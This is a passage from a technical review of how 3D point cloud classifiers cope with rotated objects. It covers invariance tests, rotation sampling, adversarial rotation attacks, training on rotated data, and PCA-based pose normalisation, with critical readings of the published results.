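$$\frac{\|\Phi(P) - \Phi(RP)\|}{\|\Phi(P)\|}$$

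for every test object and average the results. An exactly invariant method should give zero, apart from rounding. Their own features rely on distances between points and other quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, and the average deviation was between $10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is the size of ordinary rounding errors.

Their protein data show why this check is needed. DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours, lost 47.8 points when they rotated scanned trees but nothing when they rotated proteins. Protein files use arbitrary coordinate frames, so the training data already contained objects in many orientations and rotating the test set changed little, even though DGCNN is no more invariant on proteins than on trees.

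Wang and colleagues use a simple measurement to spot such datasets. For each object, they find the direction along which its points spread most, write it as an arrow of length 1, and average the arrows over the dataset. The score is the length of this average, which is near 1 if all objects point the same way. The trees scored 0.94, because trunks are vertical, and the proteins scored 0.44. An axis has no natural front end, so they choose signs that put all the arrows in one hemisphere. Random axes would therefore score 0.5 rather than 0, so the proteins show no sign of a common orientation. This score is worth computing before crediting a model for a small rotation loss on a new dataset.

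The feature check can miss errors that arise later in the classifier. In one version of the method by Wang and colleagues, rotation changed accuracy by up to 0.8 points even though the features agreed to within rounding error. A later step divided each feature by its spread over the training objects. Some features barely varied, and dividing by such a small number magnified their rounding errors enough to change a few predictions. It is therefore worth repeating the comparison on the final scores and counting how many predicted classes change.

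A small change in the features also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that features can look stable across a sweep of rotation angles while accuracy drops by 20 points at 120°.

For an equivariant network, the check can also show where errors arise. At each layer, Esteves and colleagues compared the features of a rotated object with the features of the original after the same rotation. The average relative error was 0.05 at the input and rose to 0.17 by the fifth layer. The input error came from converting the shape into distances along rays, which is only approximately equivariant, and halving the resolution in each direction raised it to 0.09. Testers should therefore rotate the object before any preprocessing, since a test that rotates the processed data would miss these errors.

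### Uneven sampling, symmetric objects and hidden surfaces

Drawing an angle for each of the x, y and z axes uniformly from the full circle does not sample SO(3) uniformly, though it is the obvious method. It favours some orientations, much as choosing latitudes uniformly would crowd points around the poles of a globe. With z as the upright axis, and turns about the axes in the order x, y, z or its reverse, 39% of objects end up within 15° of lying on their side, compared with 26% under uniform sampling. Only 1.1% end up within 15° of upright, compared with 1.7%.

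Wang and colleagues avoid this by filling a $3 \times 3$ matrix with independent normally distributed random numbers and applying the QR decomposition, which splits it into a triangular matrix and a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns of length 1. They then correct the signs of the columns of $Q$ and, if its determinant is −1, flip the sign of one column so that no mirror images remain.

Averaging accuracy over an even sweep of angles about random axes doesn't test rotations uniformly either. Half of the angles in a sweep from 0° to 180° are below 90°, but only 18% of uniformly drawn rotations turn an object by less than 90°. Two papers can therefore both report "accuracy under random rotation" for the same model and get different numbers.

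Symmetric classes such as bottles, vases and cones, which Chowdhury and colleagues left out, lower the measured accuracy loss. If yaw leaves a quarter of the test objects unchanged and the model loses 20 points on the others, the overall loss is 15 points. Partial symmetry has a similar effect at particular angles. A rectangular table looks the same after half a turn, and a square one after a quarter turn, so a test at only 90° and 180° would miss problems that appear at 45°. Reporting the loss for each class separately deals with both effects. Tilt tests can include bottles, because a leaning bottle occupies different space from an upright one.

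A more serious problem is that rotating a scan's points does not add the surfaces a scanner would newly capture if the object itself turned. With CAD models, a tester can turn the complete shape and simulate a new scan from a fixed sensor position. Sun and colleagues did something close to this for two other tests in ModelNet40-C. They traced rays onto the original surfaces from five directions, 72° apart around the vertical axis and 30° to 60° above the horizontal, and kept only the points visible from there.

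The average error rate was 55.0%, and 71.6% when the test data also imitated the line pattern of a LiDAR. Both are far above the 26.9% for small rotations, and the networks did badly from every direction. They had trained on complete objects, so these error rates mostly reflect missing surfaces. The results still suggest that testing on rotated complete shapes can badly underestimate errors on real scans.

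For real scanner data, the only full test is to scan the same object at several headings. Scanning even a few dozen objects at eight headings each would show whether the results on rotated points are reliable.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

All the scores so far are averages over rotations. The robustness that the specification asks for is stricter, because the class has to be correct at every angle in the range. Let $c_i(\theta)$ be 1 if the model classifies object $i$ correctly at angle $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ objects and a set $A$ of tested angles,

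$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{N\,|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\theta \in A} c_i(\theta), \qquad \text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\theta \in A} c_i(\theta).$$

An object that the model classifies correctly at 35 of 36 headings counts as 97% correct in the average accuracy but as a failure in the worst-case accuracy. If every object fails at exactly one heading, and these headings are spread evenly around the circle, the sweep shows a flat line at 97% while the worst-case accuracy is zero. If instead 3% of the objects fail at every heading and the rest never fail, the sweep shows the same line but the worst-case accuracy is 97%. To tell these cases apart, testers only need to save the result for each object at each heading, not just the total.

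The right measure of accuracy depends on how the classifier is used. A robot that classifies a litter bin thirty times from changing angles as it passes can take a majority vote, so an error at one angle need not change the result. A machine that gets only one look at an object can't correct errors this way, and an attacker who can choose the object's pose will look for one that the classifier gets wrong.

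Worst-case accuracy on a grid is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, since the model may fail between the tested angles. A finer grid gives a better estimate but soon requires a lot of computation. Covering the full circle of yaw and tilts of up to 15° in 5° steps, with eight directions of lean, takes 72 headings times 25 leans (including upright), or 1,800 poses per object. The ModelNet40 test set would therefore need 4.4 million classifications.

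Random search takes less computation but can miss rare failures. If an object fails in one thirty-sixth of the range, ten random tries find the failure only 25% of the time and a hundred tries 94% of the time. Even if a hundred tries find no failure, the object could still fail in about 3% of the range. A worst-case result should therefore include the number of tries.

### How Zhao and colleagues searched for bad rotations

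Zhao and colleagues made the search more efficient by learning which rotations tend to cause errors. Their first attack uses only rotations and needs access to just the model's outputs. It divides the range of each of the three rotation angles into four intervals, which gives 64 boxes of similar rotations.

The attack chooses among the boxes by Thompson sampling, a method originally for deciding which of several slot machines to play when their payouts are unknown. For each box, the attack keeps a beta distribution, which expresses how likely a rotation from that box is to fool the model. A box that has fooled the model three times in four tries, for example, has the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(4, 2)$, with a mean of 0.67. Each try then takes four steps:

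1. Draw one random number from the distribution of every box.
2. Pick the box with the highest number.
3. Draw three angles uniformly from that box, rotate the object and classify it.
4. Add 1 to the first parameter of the box if the model was wrong, or to the second if it was right.

The attack picks boxes with a good record more often, but it still sometimes picks boxes with few tries because their distributions are wide. It uses the results from one object when attacking the next.

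Zhao and colleagues tested four networks on 2,000 objects. They had trained all four with random rotations of any angle about the upright axis, as well as random scaling, shifting and jitter. The attack success rates below are for ModelNet40, with angles from the full circle, and count only objects that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | Fooled after 1 try | Within 2 tries | Within 10 tries |
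|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| PointNet++ | 83.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| DGCNN | 79.6% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| RS-CNN | 85.7% | 94.2% | 96.8% |

RS-CNN, the fourth network, learns from the geometric relations between neighbouring points. On ShapeNet objects, ten tries fooled the four networks 93.0% to 98.1% of the time.

The most important result is in the first column, where one try was enough for most objects. Under unrestricted rotation, the average case is therefore already almost as bad as the worst case. This agrees with PointNet's z/SO(3) accuracy of 14.7%, which means that a single random rotation makes it misclassify roughly five in six of the objects it recognises upright. The attack's first try succeeds slightly more often, presumably because the attack has learned from earlier objects.

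Zhao and colleagues also report that rotated and slightly deformed objects that fool one network usually fool the others, with success rates from 80.6% to 95.8%. They present this as a strength of the attack, but the claim is weakened by how well a single try with a rotation works. Objects made to fool PointNet fooled DGCNN 80.6% of the time, barely above the 79.6% success rate of the single try. Most large rotations fool most networks, so finding one that fools several doesn't require a sophisticated attack.

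### Small angles and the 95% figure

The search is more informative when the angles are small. Zhao and colleagues attacked PointNet on ModelNet40, limiting each of the three angles and allowing up to 100 tries per object. The last column of the table gives results for a second attack, which can also stretch the object.

| Limit on each angle | Rotation only | Rotation and stretching |
|---|---|---|
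| ±90° | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| ±45° | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| ±5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The limits apply to each axis separately, so the total rotation can reach 20° in the ±11.25° row, 9.9° in the ±5.6° row and 4.9° in the ±2.81° row. In the ±11.25° row, an object can lean by up to 17°, slightly more than the 15° in the sidewalk robot's specification. PointNet failed somewhere in this range on 69.5% of the objects it had recognised, so at most 30.5% were robust. Training with every yaw is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust to small tilts.

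Zhao and colleagues found that, within the ±11.25° range, attacks became less likely to succeed as the angles approached zero, so someone with few tries should start at the edges of the range.

The second attack starts from a rotation found by the first. If that rotation doesn't fool the model, the attack changes all nine entries of the matrix $A$ that multiplies the points, in up to 1,000 small steps. These steps follow the gradient, which shows how each entry affects the model's scores, so the attacker needs access to the inside of the network. The attack minimises

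$$\sigma(A^\top A - I) + \lambda\, g(PA^\top),$$

where $g$ is small when the model gives the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the largest relative change in squared length that $A$ causes in any direction. It is zero for a rotation and grows as the matrix stretches or squeezes the object.

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 95% "even within an imperceptible rotation range" of ±2.81°. That figure is for the second attack. Rotation alone, within the same limits, succeeded on 5.5% of objects.

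The stretching was often large enough to see. In the ±2.81° row, the first term averaged 0.356 among the objects that the attack stretched or squeezed, which corresponds to making an object 16% longer or 20% shorter in some direction. The largest value was 2.6, which corresponds to stretching an object to 1.9 times its length. Averaged over all attacked objects, the term rose from 0.001 at ±90° to 0.287 at ±2.81°, as rotation alone caused fewer misclassifications.

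The limit of ±2.81° also applies only to the starting rotation. The later steps penalise stretching but not turning, and nothing in the algorithm keeps the final matrix within the original angles. The 95.5% figure therefore applies to general linear distortions that start near the upright pose. The figure for rotation alone is 5.5%, though the true share of vulnerable objects may be higher because a search of 100 tries can miss failures.

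## Training on rotated objects

### How augmentation works

A classifier that fails on rotated objects can often be improved by training it on rotated objects. This method, called augmentation, needs no change to the network. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take an object $P$ with class $y$ from the training set.
2. Draw a random rotation $R$ from a chosen distribution, for example all yaws with equal probability.
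3. Multiply every point by $R$ and keep the label $y$.
4. Compute the network's scores for $RP$ and the loss $L$, a number that grows as the score for $y$ falls behind the others.
5. Change the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The next time the same object comes up, it gets a new rotation. Over many steps the weights $w$ move towards a minimum of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(P,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\;L\big(f_w(RP),\,y\big),$$

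which is the loss averaged over both objects and rotations.

The third step assumes that the label is still correct after the rotation. This is true of "person" at any angle, but if the classifier has a second output that separates standing from lying, a 90° tilt would train that output on the wrong label unless the label is changed too.

ShapeNet models stand upright and have a marked front direction, as *Self-supervised Learning of Point Clouds via Orientation Estimation* (2020) notes. Without augmentation, a network might train on chairs that all face the same way. Objects in real rooms and streets face different ways but are mostly upright, so the usual default is random yaw, which changes the direction an object faces and keeps it upright.

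Yaw is also much easier to cover than SO(3). Chowdhury and colleagues trained their networks on 20 altered copies of each object in each of 80 passes through the data, for a total of 1,600 copies per object. If 1,600 copies have random yaws, about 89 of them are within 10° of any given heading. For rotations drawn uniformly from SO(3), the share within an angle $\varphi$ (in radians) of a given rotation is $(\varphi - \sin\varphi)/\pi$. An average of only 0.45 copies would then be within 10°, so for most test rotations the network has never trained on that object in a similar pose. If the copies had random yaws and tilts of up to 15°, about 26 would be within 10° of an upright pose.

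### Why there is no guarantee

An invariant network gives the same scores for $P$ and $RP$ for any object because of how it computes them. An augmented network gives only approximately the same scores, and only to the extent that its training generalizes to new objects and to angles between the ones it trained on. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that invariance acquired in training is not guaranteed outside the tested range.

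Averaging the loss adds to the problem. If the network misclassifies a bicycle at one heading in 36, the error adds little to the average loss, so training does little to correct it.

The success of rotation augmentation seems to depend on how densely the training rotations fill the range and how much the right answer varies between them. Wang, Yang and Tao (2022) argue in *ART-Point* that augmentation can hardly produce robustness to arbitrary rotations because the number of rotated copies is astronomical. But the number alone can't be the obstacle, because there are infinitely many yaw angles too, and augmentation handles those very well.

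### What yaw training leaves uncovered

Park and Park provide the clearest evidence on coverage. Their yaw-trained PointNet++ lost 42 points of accuracy on tilted S3DIS rooms but only 1 under yaw. Under tilt, PointNet lost 48 points and the newer PointNeXt-S lost 53. The equivariant networks in the same paper were unaffected by rotation. Park and Park's conclusion that training augmentation, rather than architecture, determines robustness is therefore fair for the other three networks, which have no built-in protection, but not for networks in general.

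Their other results use mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual score for segmentation. Let $A$ be the set of points that the network labels as, say, chair legs, and $B$ the set of points that really belong to legs. The score for that part is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If 100 points belong to the legs and the network labels 90 points as legs, 80 of them correctly, the union has 110 points and the IoU is 80/110, or 0.73. The mIoU averages this over the parts of each object and then over all objects on ShapeNetPart, and over the 13 classes on S3DIS.

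As the tilt of the S3DIS rooms increased from zero to 60°, mIoU fell steadily from 0.627 to 0.088. Yaw rotations of the same size did not change mIoU.

To test whether coverage causes the difference, Park and Park trained PointNet++ on ShapeNetPart four times, changing only the training rotations. The table gives the mIoU for each combination of training and test rotations.

| Training rotations | Test: upright | Test: yaw | Test: tilt | Test: SO(3) |
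|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.828 | 0.390 | 0.505 | 0.447 |
| Yaw | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.529 | 0.539 |
| Tilt | 0.826 | 0.733 | 0.813 | 0.779 |
| SO(3) | 0.820 | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.805 |

Yaw training removed almost all of the loss under yaw but raised the score under tilt by only 0.024. Tilt training carried over much better. The tilt-trained network scored 0.733 under yaw, although it had never trained on a pure yaw, possibly because tilting changes all three coordinates, so the network can't rely on any one of them, while yaw training leaves height as a reliable cue.

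With SO(3) training, accuracy stayed above 0.80 throughout and fell by only 0.008 on upright objects. The drop was nearly the same in a second set of runs, from 0.842 to 0.835. For a model that only has to withstand yaw, the more relevant comparison is between 0.824 after yaw training and 0.804 after SO(3) training, since covering unneeded tilts lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

The rotations in the SO(3) column are somewhat milder than the name suggests, because Park and Park sampled the angle of rotation uniformly, which produces far more small rotations than sampling uniformly from SO(3). They report that sampling uniformly from SO(3) led to the same conclusions.

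### Why full rotation costs more in classification

Zhao and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy. They trained PointNet on ModelNet40, rotating each training object about all three axes with probability $p$, and repeated the training 15 times for each of eleven values of $p$ from 0 to 1. When every object was rotated, mean accuracy fell to 69.5%. With $p$ between 0.1 and 0.3, it stayed at around 90%, and the success rate of their rotation attack dropped to around 80%. They call this a relatively efficient defence, but that success rate is still high. They also don't say whether they measured accuracy on upright or rotated objects.

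The difference in task probably explains part of the gap. In Park and Park's segmentation test, the network receives the object's category as an input, so for an airplane it only has to separate the wings, fuselage and tail. A classifier has to find the category itself, and the upright direction can help it distinguish similar shapes. Segmentation also provides a label for every point, while classification provides one per object. Park and Park note that SO(3) training reduces performance less in segmentation than in classification.

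Accuracy also depends on the network. When Wang, Yang and Tao trained three classifiers on randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects and tested them on other randomly rotated objects, PointNet reached 74.4%, PointNet++ 80.1% and DGCNN 85.7%. Unlike PointNet, the other two compare neighbouring points, and relations between neighbours change less under rotation than raw coordinates do.

Results differ even for the same network and dataset. The 74.4% for PointNet is lower than the 83.6% that Esteves and colleagues reported under SO(3)/SO(3), but higher than Zhao and colleagues' 69.5%. A spread of 14 points must come from differences in training or testing, such as the number of training passes, the learning rate or how rotations are sampled. Training time is a plausible cause, because a network needs more steps to fit objects in every pose than in a single pose. In *Discretizing Group-Convolutional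 Neural Networks for 3D Geometry in Feature Space* (2026), a network without built-in rotation handling scored about 88% on aligned ScanObjectNN objects after only 15 passes. With random rotations in training and testing, it scored about 50% on ScanObjectNN and about 72% on ModelNet40.

No single figure therefore describes the accuracy lost to full augmentation. A developer can tell which cause applies by also measuring accuracy on rotated training objects. If that is low too, the network hasn't fitted its data and needs longer training or more capacity. If it is high but test accuracy is low, the network needs more objects or a narrower range of rotations.

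### Training on the hardest rotations

Random rotations are often easy ones, and a network gains little from an object that it already classifies correctly. ART-Point replaces the average over rotations with a maximum:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(P,y)}\Big[\max_{R \in \mathrm{SO}(3)} L\big(f_w(RP),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is adversarial training, in which an attack supplies the training data. Computing the exact maximum isn't feasible, so Wang, Yang and Tao search for a rotation with a high loss by following the gradient. From the formula for yaw, a small turn about the z-axis changes $x$ at the rate $-y$ and $y$ at the rate $x$. The loss therefore changes with the angle $\phi_z$ at the rate

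$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_z} = \sum_i \left( x_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} - y_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the coordinates of point $i$. This has the same form as a torque. If the gradient at each point were a force, the sum would be the total turning effect about the axis.

The search starts from random angles and computes this rate for all three axes. It then turns the object by a small fixed step about the axis with the largest rate, in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Because it changes only angles, the result is always a pure rotation, unlike the second attack by Zhao and colleagues, which could stretch the object.

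Training directly on these rotations made the network overfit to the narrow set of poses that the attack produced, and PointNet reached only 55.8% accuracy on randomly rotated objects. Wang, Yang and Tao had noticed that a rotation that fools a network on one bench often fools it on other benches. They therefore store the angles found for all objects of a class in a pool, and during training rotate each object by angles drawn at random from its class's pool. This raised the accuracy to 84.3%. To avoid repeatedly alternating between attack and training, they fill the pool once by attacking three trained networks, and then retrain the target network on it.

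The table compares this method with ordinary augmentation by random rotations on ModelNet40, in percent.

| Network | Training | Aligned test | Random rotations | Attacked test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Random rotations | 76.7 | 74.4 | 55.6 |
| PointNet | ART-Point | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| PointNet++ | Random rotations | 82.3 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| PointNet++ | ART-Point | 88.6 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
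| DGCNN | Random rotations | 87.6 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| DGCNN | ART-Point | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.5 |

The last column can't be worst-case accuracy. The hardest rotation for an object is by definition at least as hard as a random one, but all three ART-Point networks scored higher under attack than under random rotation. Perhaps the attack keeps producing rotations like those in the training pool, which the network has learned to handle. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 12.8% against the ART-Point version of PointNet. If that rate covers only objects the network had recognised before the attack, it would still classify about 75% of the test set correctly, not 85.6%.

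The column for random rotations is more reliable, but its baseline is weak. PointNet's 84.3% is ten points above ordinary augmentation in this paper, but less than one point above the 83.6% from Esteves and colleagues. Against the same two baselines, PointNet++'s advantage shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.5. PointNet's accuracy on random rotations still rose with stronger searches, from 81.5% with one search step to 82.8% with five and 84.3% with ten, so hard rotations seem to help, though probably by less than the table suggests.

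### Learning from an invariant teacher

*Rotation Perturbation Robustness in Point Cloud Analysis* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses small rotations, such as those caused by a shifted sensor. Its method, manifold distillation, trains two networks together. The teacher, RIConv++, uses distances and angles that rotation doesn't change, while the student uses ordinary coordinates. The student learns both to predict the correct classes and to imitate the teacher. Only the student is kept after training, so classification doesn't require computing those distances and angles.

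The student's accuracy depended on how it was trained to imitate the teacher. On ScanObjectNN, the student alone reached 71.8% under small rotations, and forcing its features to match the teacher's lowered this to 69.2%, because the two networks' features differ too much for a direct match. Xu and colleagues then trained the student to reproduce how strongly the teacher relates the patches of an object to one another. This raised accuracy to 81.0%, and a further constraint on the features raised it to 81.8%.

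The tests used objects rotated by random angles between 0° and 30°. "Augmented" means ordinary augmentation over the same range. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| PointNet, augmented | 86.7 | 75.9 |
| DGCNN | 80.6 | 69.3 |
| DGCNN, augmented | 88.7 | 78.0 |
| RIConv++ (the teacher) | 88.2 | 80.0 |
| Distilled student | 89.6 | 81.8 |

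Most of the improvement came from plain augmentation. It raised PointNet by 21 points on ModelNet40, and distillation beat the augmented DGCNN by only 0.9 points there and 3.8 on the real scans. The table has no student trained with plain augmentation, so some of that lead may come from the student's design. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for a limited range of angles.

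Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation-Adaptive Point Cloud Domain Generalization via Intricate Orientation Learning*, address a harder case, where objects are rotated and also come from a different source than the training data, such as real scans after training on CAD models. They argue that rotation augmentation doesn't easily give robustness when the source changes, and they train repeatedly on difficult orientations, an approach similar to ART-Point's.

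General-purpose augmentation does not replace training on rotated objects. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports results for PointNet++ with three methods that mix two training objects into one. Compared with standard training, these methods cut the average error over the 15 kinds of damage in ModelNet40-C by 8% to 21%, but raised the error under rotation by 4% to 9%.

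### Choosing the training rotations

For yaw alone, random yaw over the full circle is enough, and there is no reason to pay for more. Small tilts have to be added explicitly. For the sidewalk robot, with its 15° limit, each training copy could get a yaw $\theta$ and a direction of lean drawn uniformly from the full circle, and a tilt of

$$\alpha = \arccos\big(1 - v\,(1 - \cos\alpha_{\max})\big),$$

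with $v$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha_{\max}$ to 20° rather than 15° gives poses at the limit training examples on both sides. Half of these copies lean by more than 14°, which is more than most objects on a sidewalk do, so it makes sense to leave a share of the copies upright. The right share is a matter for testing. Toppled cones and bins need their resting poses added separately, each with random yaw and a small tilt.

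If the worst case matters, the search from ART-Point can run within the same limits, so that it finds the hardest permitted rotations instead of ones that turn a bicycle upside down.

Testing accuracy across a range of tilt angles shows what has gone wrong. If accuracy falls as the tilt grows, as it did in Park and Park's tilted rooms, the training range is too narrow. If accuracy is lower by a similar amount at every angle, including upright, the range is too wide for the network or the training was too short. Chowdhury and colleagues saw this when widening their augmentation lowered DGCNN's accuracy on unrotated objects from 95.0% to 84.7%. Even if accuracy is similarly high at every angle, finding the worst-case rotation takes a separate search. When retraining isn't possible, the remaining option is to rotate the object before passing it to the model, as Park and Park do by searching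 for the pose in which a fixed model is most confident.

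## Normalising the input to a standard position, size and pose

Normalisation moves, scales or rotates every input to a standard position, size or pose before classification. If two inputs have exactly the same coordinates after normalisation, the classifier gives them the same scores, whatever weights it has learned. Augmentation does not guarantee this. Position and size are simple to normalise exactly. Pose is harder because, although every shape has a centre, many have no obvious orientation.

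### Centring and scaling

Let $\bar p$ be the average of the points and $m$ the distance from $\bar p$ to the farthest point. Centring and scaling to the unit sphere replace each point $p_i$ by $(p_i - \bar p)/m$. If the object moves by $t$ and grows by a factor $s$, the average becomes $s\bar p + t$ and the farthest distance becomes $sm$, so that

$$\frac{(s\,p_i + t) - (s\,\bar p + t)}{s\,m} = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{m}.$$

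Centring and rescaling cancel any shift or change of size exactly, but they do not cancel a rotation, which turns $p_i - \bar p$ and leaves $m$ unchanged. Centring still simplifies the problem, because it makes the position of the rotation axis irrelevant. Turning an object about a point $c$ takes $p$ to $R(p - c) + c = Rp + (c - Rc)$, and centring removes the last term because it shifts all points equally.

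Random yaw rotation during PointNet's training augments the data without normalising it, so the trained network still receives different coordinates for the same chair at two different headings.

Dividing by the farthest distance from the centre can let a single stray point spoil the scaling. Suppose 1,023 points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre and one stray point lies at a distance of 5. The stray point moves the average position by only 0.005, but it shrinks the object to a fifth of its proper size. Dividing by the root mean square distance is safer. If that distance was 0.6 before, the stray point raises it by about 3%.

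Partial scans cause errors in both centring and scaling. If a scanner is directly behind a car 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, it records only the rear, so the computed centre is 2 m from the true one, and scaling makes the rear 1.9 times as large as it would be in a complete scan. From the side, the factor is only 1.1. The car's apparent size therefore changes with its heading, even though scaling is meant to remove differences in size. Because LiDAR measures true lengths, one remedy is to divide every object's coordinates by the same fixed length, which also preserves the size difference between a car and a toy car. This doesn't correct the centre, and the classifier still has to learn from partial scans.

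### Turning an object to its principal axes

The usual way to extend normalisation to rotation is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points spread most. *Endowing Deep 3D Models with Rotation Invariance* (2019) was an early application to point cloud networks. The method starts from the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - \bar p)(p_i - \bar p)^\top.$$

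For any direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top C\, v$ is the variance of the points along $v$. The eigenvectors $e_1, e_2, e_3$ of $C$ are the principal axes, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $e_k$. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $E$, the canonical pose consists of the points

$$q_i = E^\top (p_i - \bar p).$$

*A Closer Look at Rotation-invariant Deep Point Cloud Analysis* (Li, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof of invariance. A rotation $R$ changes $C$ to $RCR^\top$, whose eigenvectors are $Re_1, Re_2, Re_3$. The new coordinates are therefore $(RE)^\top R(p_i - \bar p) = E^\top(p_i - \bar p)$, the same as before. PCA meets the condition that PointNet's T-Net does not, because PCA's alignment matrix changes from $E^\top$ to $E^\top R^\top$ when the object turns.

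The proof assumes that the eigenvectors are unique, but they aren't, because if $e_1$ is an eigenvector, so is $-e_1$. Three axes with two possible signs each give 8 combinations, and the axes can come in 6 orders, giving 48 frames. Half of these are mirror images, with determinant −1, and discarding them leaves 24. Sorting the axes by the spread of the data along each one leaves 4.

A four-point paper dart shows how this works. Its nose is at $(3, 0, 0)$, its tail at $(-1, 0, 0)$ and its wing tips at $(-1, 2, 0)$ and $(-1, -2, 0)$. The average is zero, and the variances along the three axes are 3, 2 and 0. A yaw of 30° moves the nose to $(2.60, 1.5, 0)$ and changes the covariance matrix to

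$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.75 & 0.433 & 0 \\ 0.433 & 2.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are again 3, 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 3 is $(0.866, 0.5, 0)$, pointing along the turned dart. Measured along this axis, the nose is at $2.60 \times 0.866 + 1.5 \times 0.5 = 3$, as it was before the turn. The software could equally well return $(-0.866, -0.5, 0)$, which would put the nose at −3. The dart is flat and has matching wings, so its four poses look like only two, nose forward and nose backward, but a fin on top would make all four different.

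Widening the wings, so that their tips are at $(-1, \pm 2.4, 0)$, raises the variance across them to 2.88, just below the 3 along the body. If noise then moves each wing tip outwards by 0.1, the variance across the wings becomes 3.125, so the wing direction becomes the first axis and the canonical pose turns by 90°. When the shape is scaled to the unit sphere, each tip has moved by 0.033, less than two standard deviations of the jitter that PointNet's training adds to every coordinate.

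The axes can also stop partway. In the plane, the first axis makes an angle $\psi$ with the x-axis, where

$$\tan 2\psi = \frac{2\,C_{xy}}{C_{xx} - C_{yy}}.$$

When the two variances are close, the denominator is small and a slight asymmetry has a large effect. Moving one tip forward by 0.1 turns the first axis by 3° on the original dart and by 30° on the wide-winged dart.

Square tables, square bins and other objects with a quarter-turn symmetry have two exactly equal variances, so the angle depends only on noise. A square table can end up with its edges at 45° to the axes in one scan and parallel to them in the next. A round vase also has two equal variances, but this does no harm because it looks the same at every angle.

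Invariance only requires that rotated copies of one object end up in the same pose, but good accuracy also requires that different objects of the same category end up in similar poses. PCA was not designed for that. It sorts axes by spread, so if one airplane is longer than it is wide and another is wider than it is long, the fuselage of the first ends up where the second has its wings. *Deep Positional and Relational Feature Learning for Rotation-Invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2020) notes that PCA may align objects of the same category poorly, and expands each PCA pose into a set of 120 poses.

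### Giving the network all the poses

The simplest response to several valid poses is to use them all. Li and colleagues keep all 24, because nothing in the mathematics says that the largest spread belongs on the x-axis. A small network called a pose selector receives the 24 poses $P_1, \dots, P_{24}$ side by side and assigns them weights $w_d$ that add up to 1. The classifier, DGCNN in their tests, then receives the weighted sum

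$$P_{\text{sel}} = \sum_{d=1}^{24} w_d\, P_d.$$

The weighted sum of the 24 poses is a true rotated copy of the object only if one weight is close to 1. Equal weights would shrink every object to a single point, because the poses cancel out. The formula allows such blending, so the selector has to learn to put nearly all the weight on one pose.

The selector's choice can also depend on which pose comes first in its input, and the pose that PCA software returns is unpredictable. Li and colleagues train on shuffled orders to reduce this effect. At test time they can also run the network once for each of the 24 possible starting poses and average the scores. This average is exactly invariant as long as the three spreads differ, because every rotated copy leads to the same 24 inputs, but it takes 24 times the computation. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2024) object in *Local-consistent Transformation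 Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* that such blending needs extensive augmentation and is only approximately invariant, which is true of a single run.

*A General Framework for Rotation Invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (Luo and Gao, 2024) sorts the axes and keeps four poses. Four copies of a network with shared weights process one pose each. At every stage, the method takes the largest value of each feature across the four copies and passes it to all of them. At the end, it combines their features point by point. None of these operations depends on the order of the poses, so the result is rotation invariant without repeated runs. The four copies can run in parallel but need about four times the memory.

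Luo and Gao also stretch training objects by random factors along the coordinate axes. This changes which spread is largest, so the network trains on the same object in several canonical poses, including those that noise might produce when two spreads are nearly equal. Without the stretching, their best way of combining features reached 88.3% on ModelNet40.

The table gives accuracies in percent. On ModelNet40, the upright objects faced in random directions, while the ScanObjectNN objects kept their original alignment.

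| Network and dataset | Upright in training and test | Upright in training, any rotation in test | Any rotation in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 92.2 | 20.6 | 81.1 |
| with 24 poses, one run | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| with 24 poses, averaged | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | 87.3 | 17.7 | 71.8 |
| with 24 poses, one run | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| with 24 poses, averaged | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
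| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 91.9 | 18.4 | 74.7 |
| with 4 poses | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

With averaging, full rotation invariance lowered DGCNN's accuracy on upright objects by only 0.6 percentage points on either dataset. For objects in any orientation, PCA beat training on random rotations by 10 to 16 percentage points. The PointNet++ comparison is less exact because the plain network used 5,000 points per object with surface normals, while Luo and Gao's main results used 1,024 points without normals.

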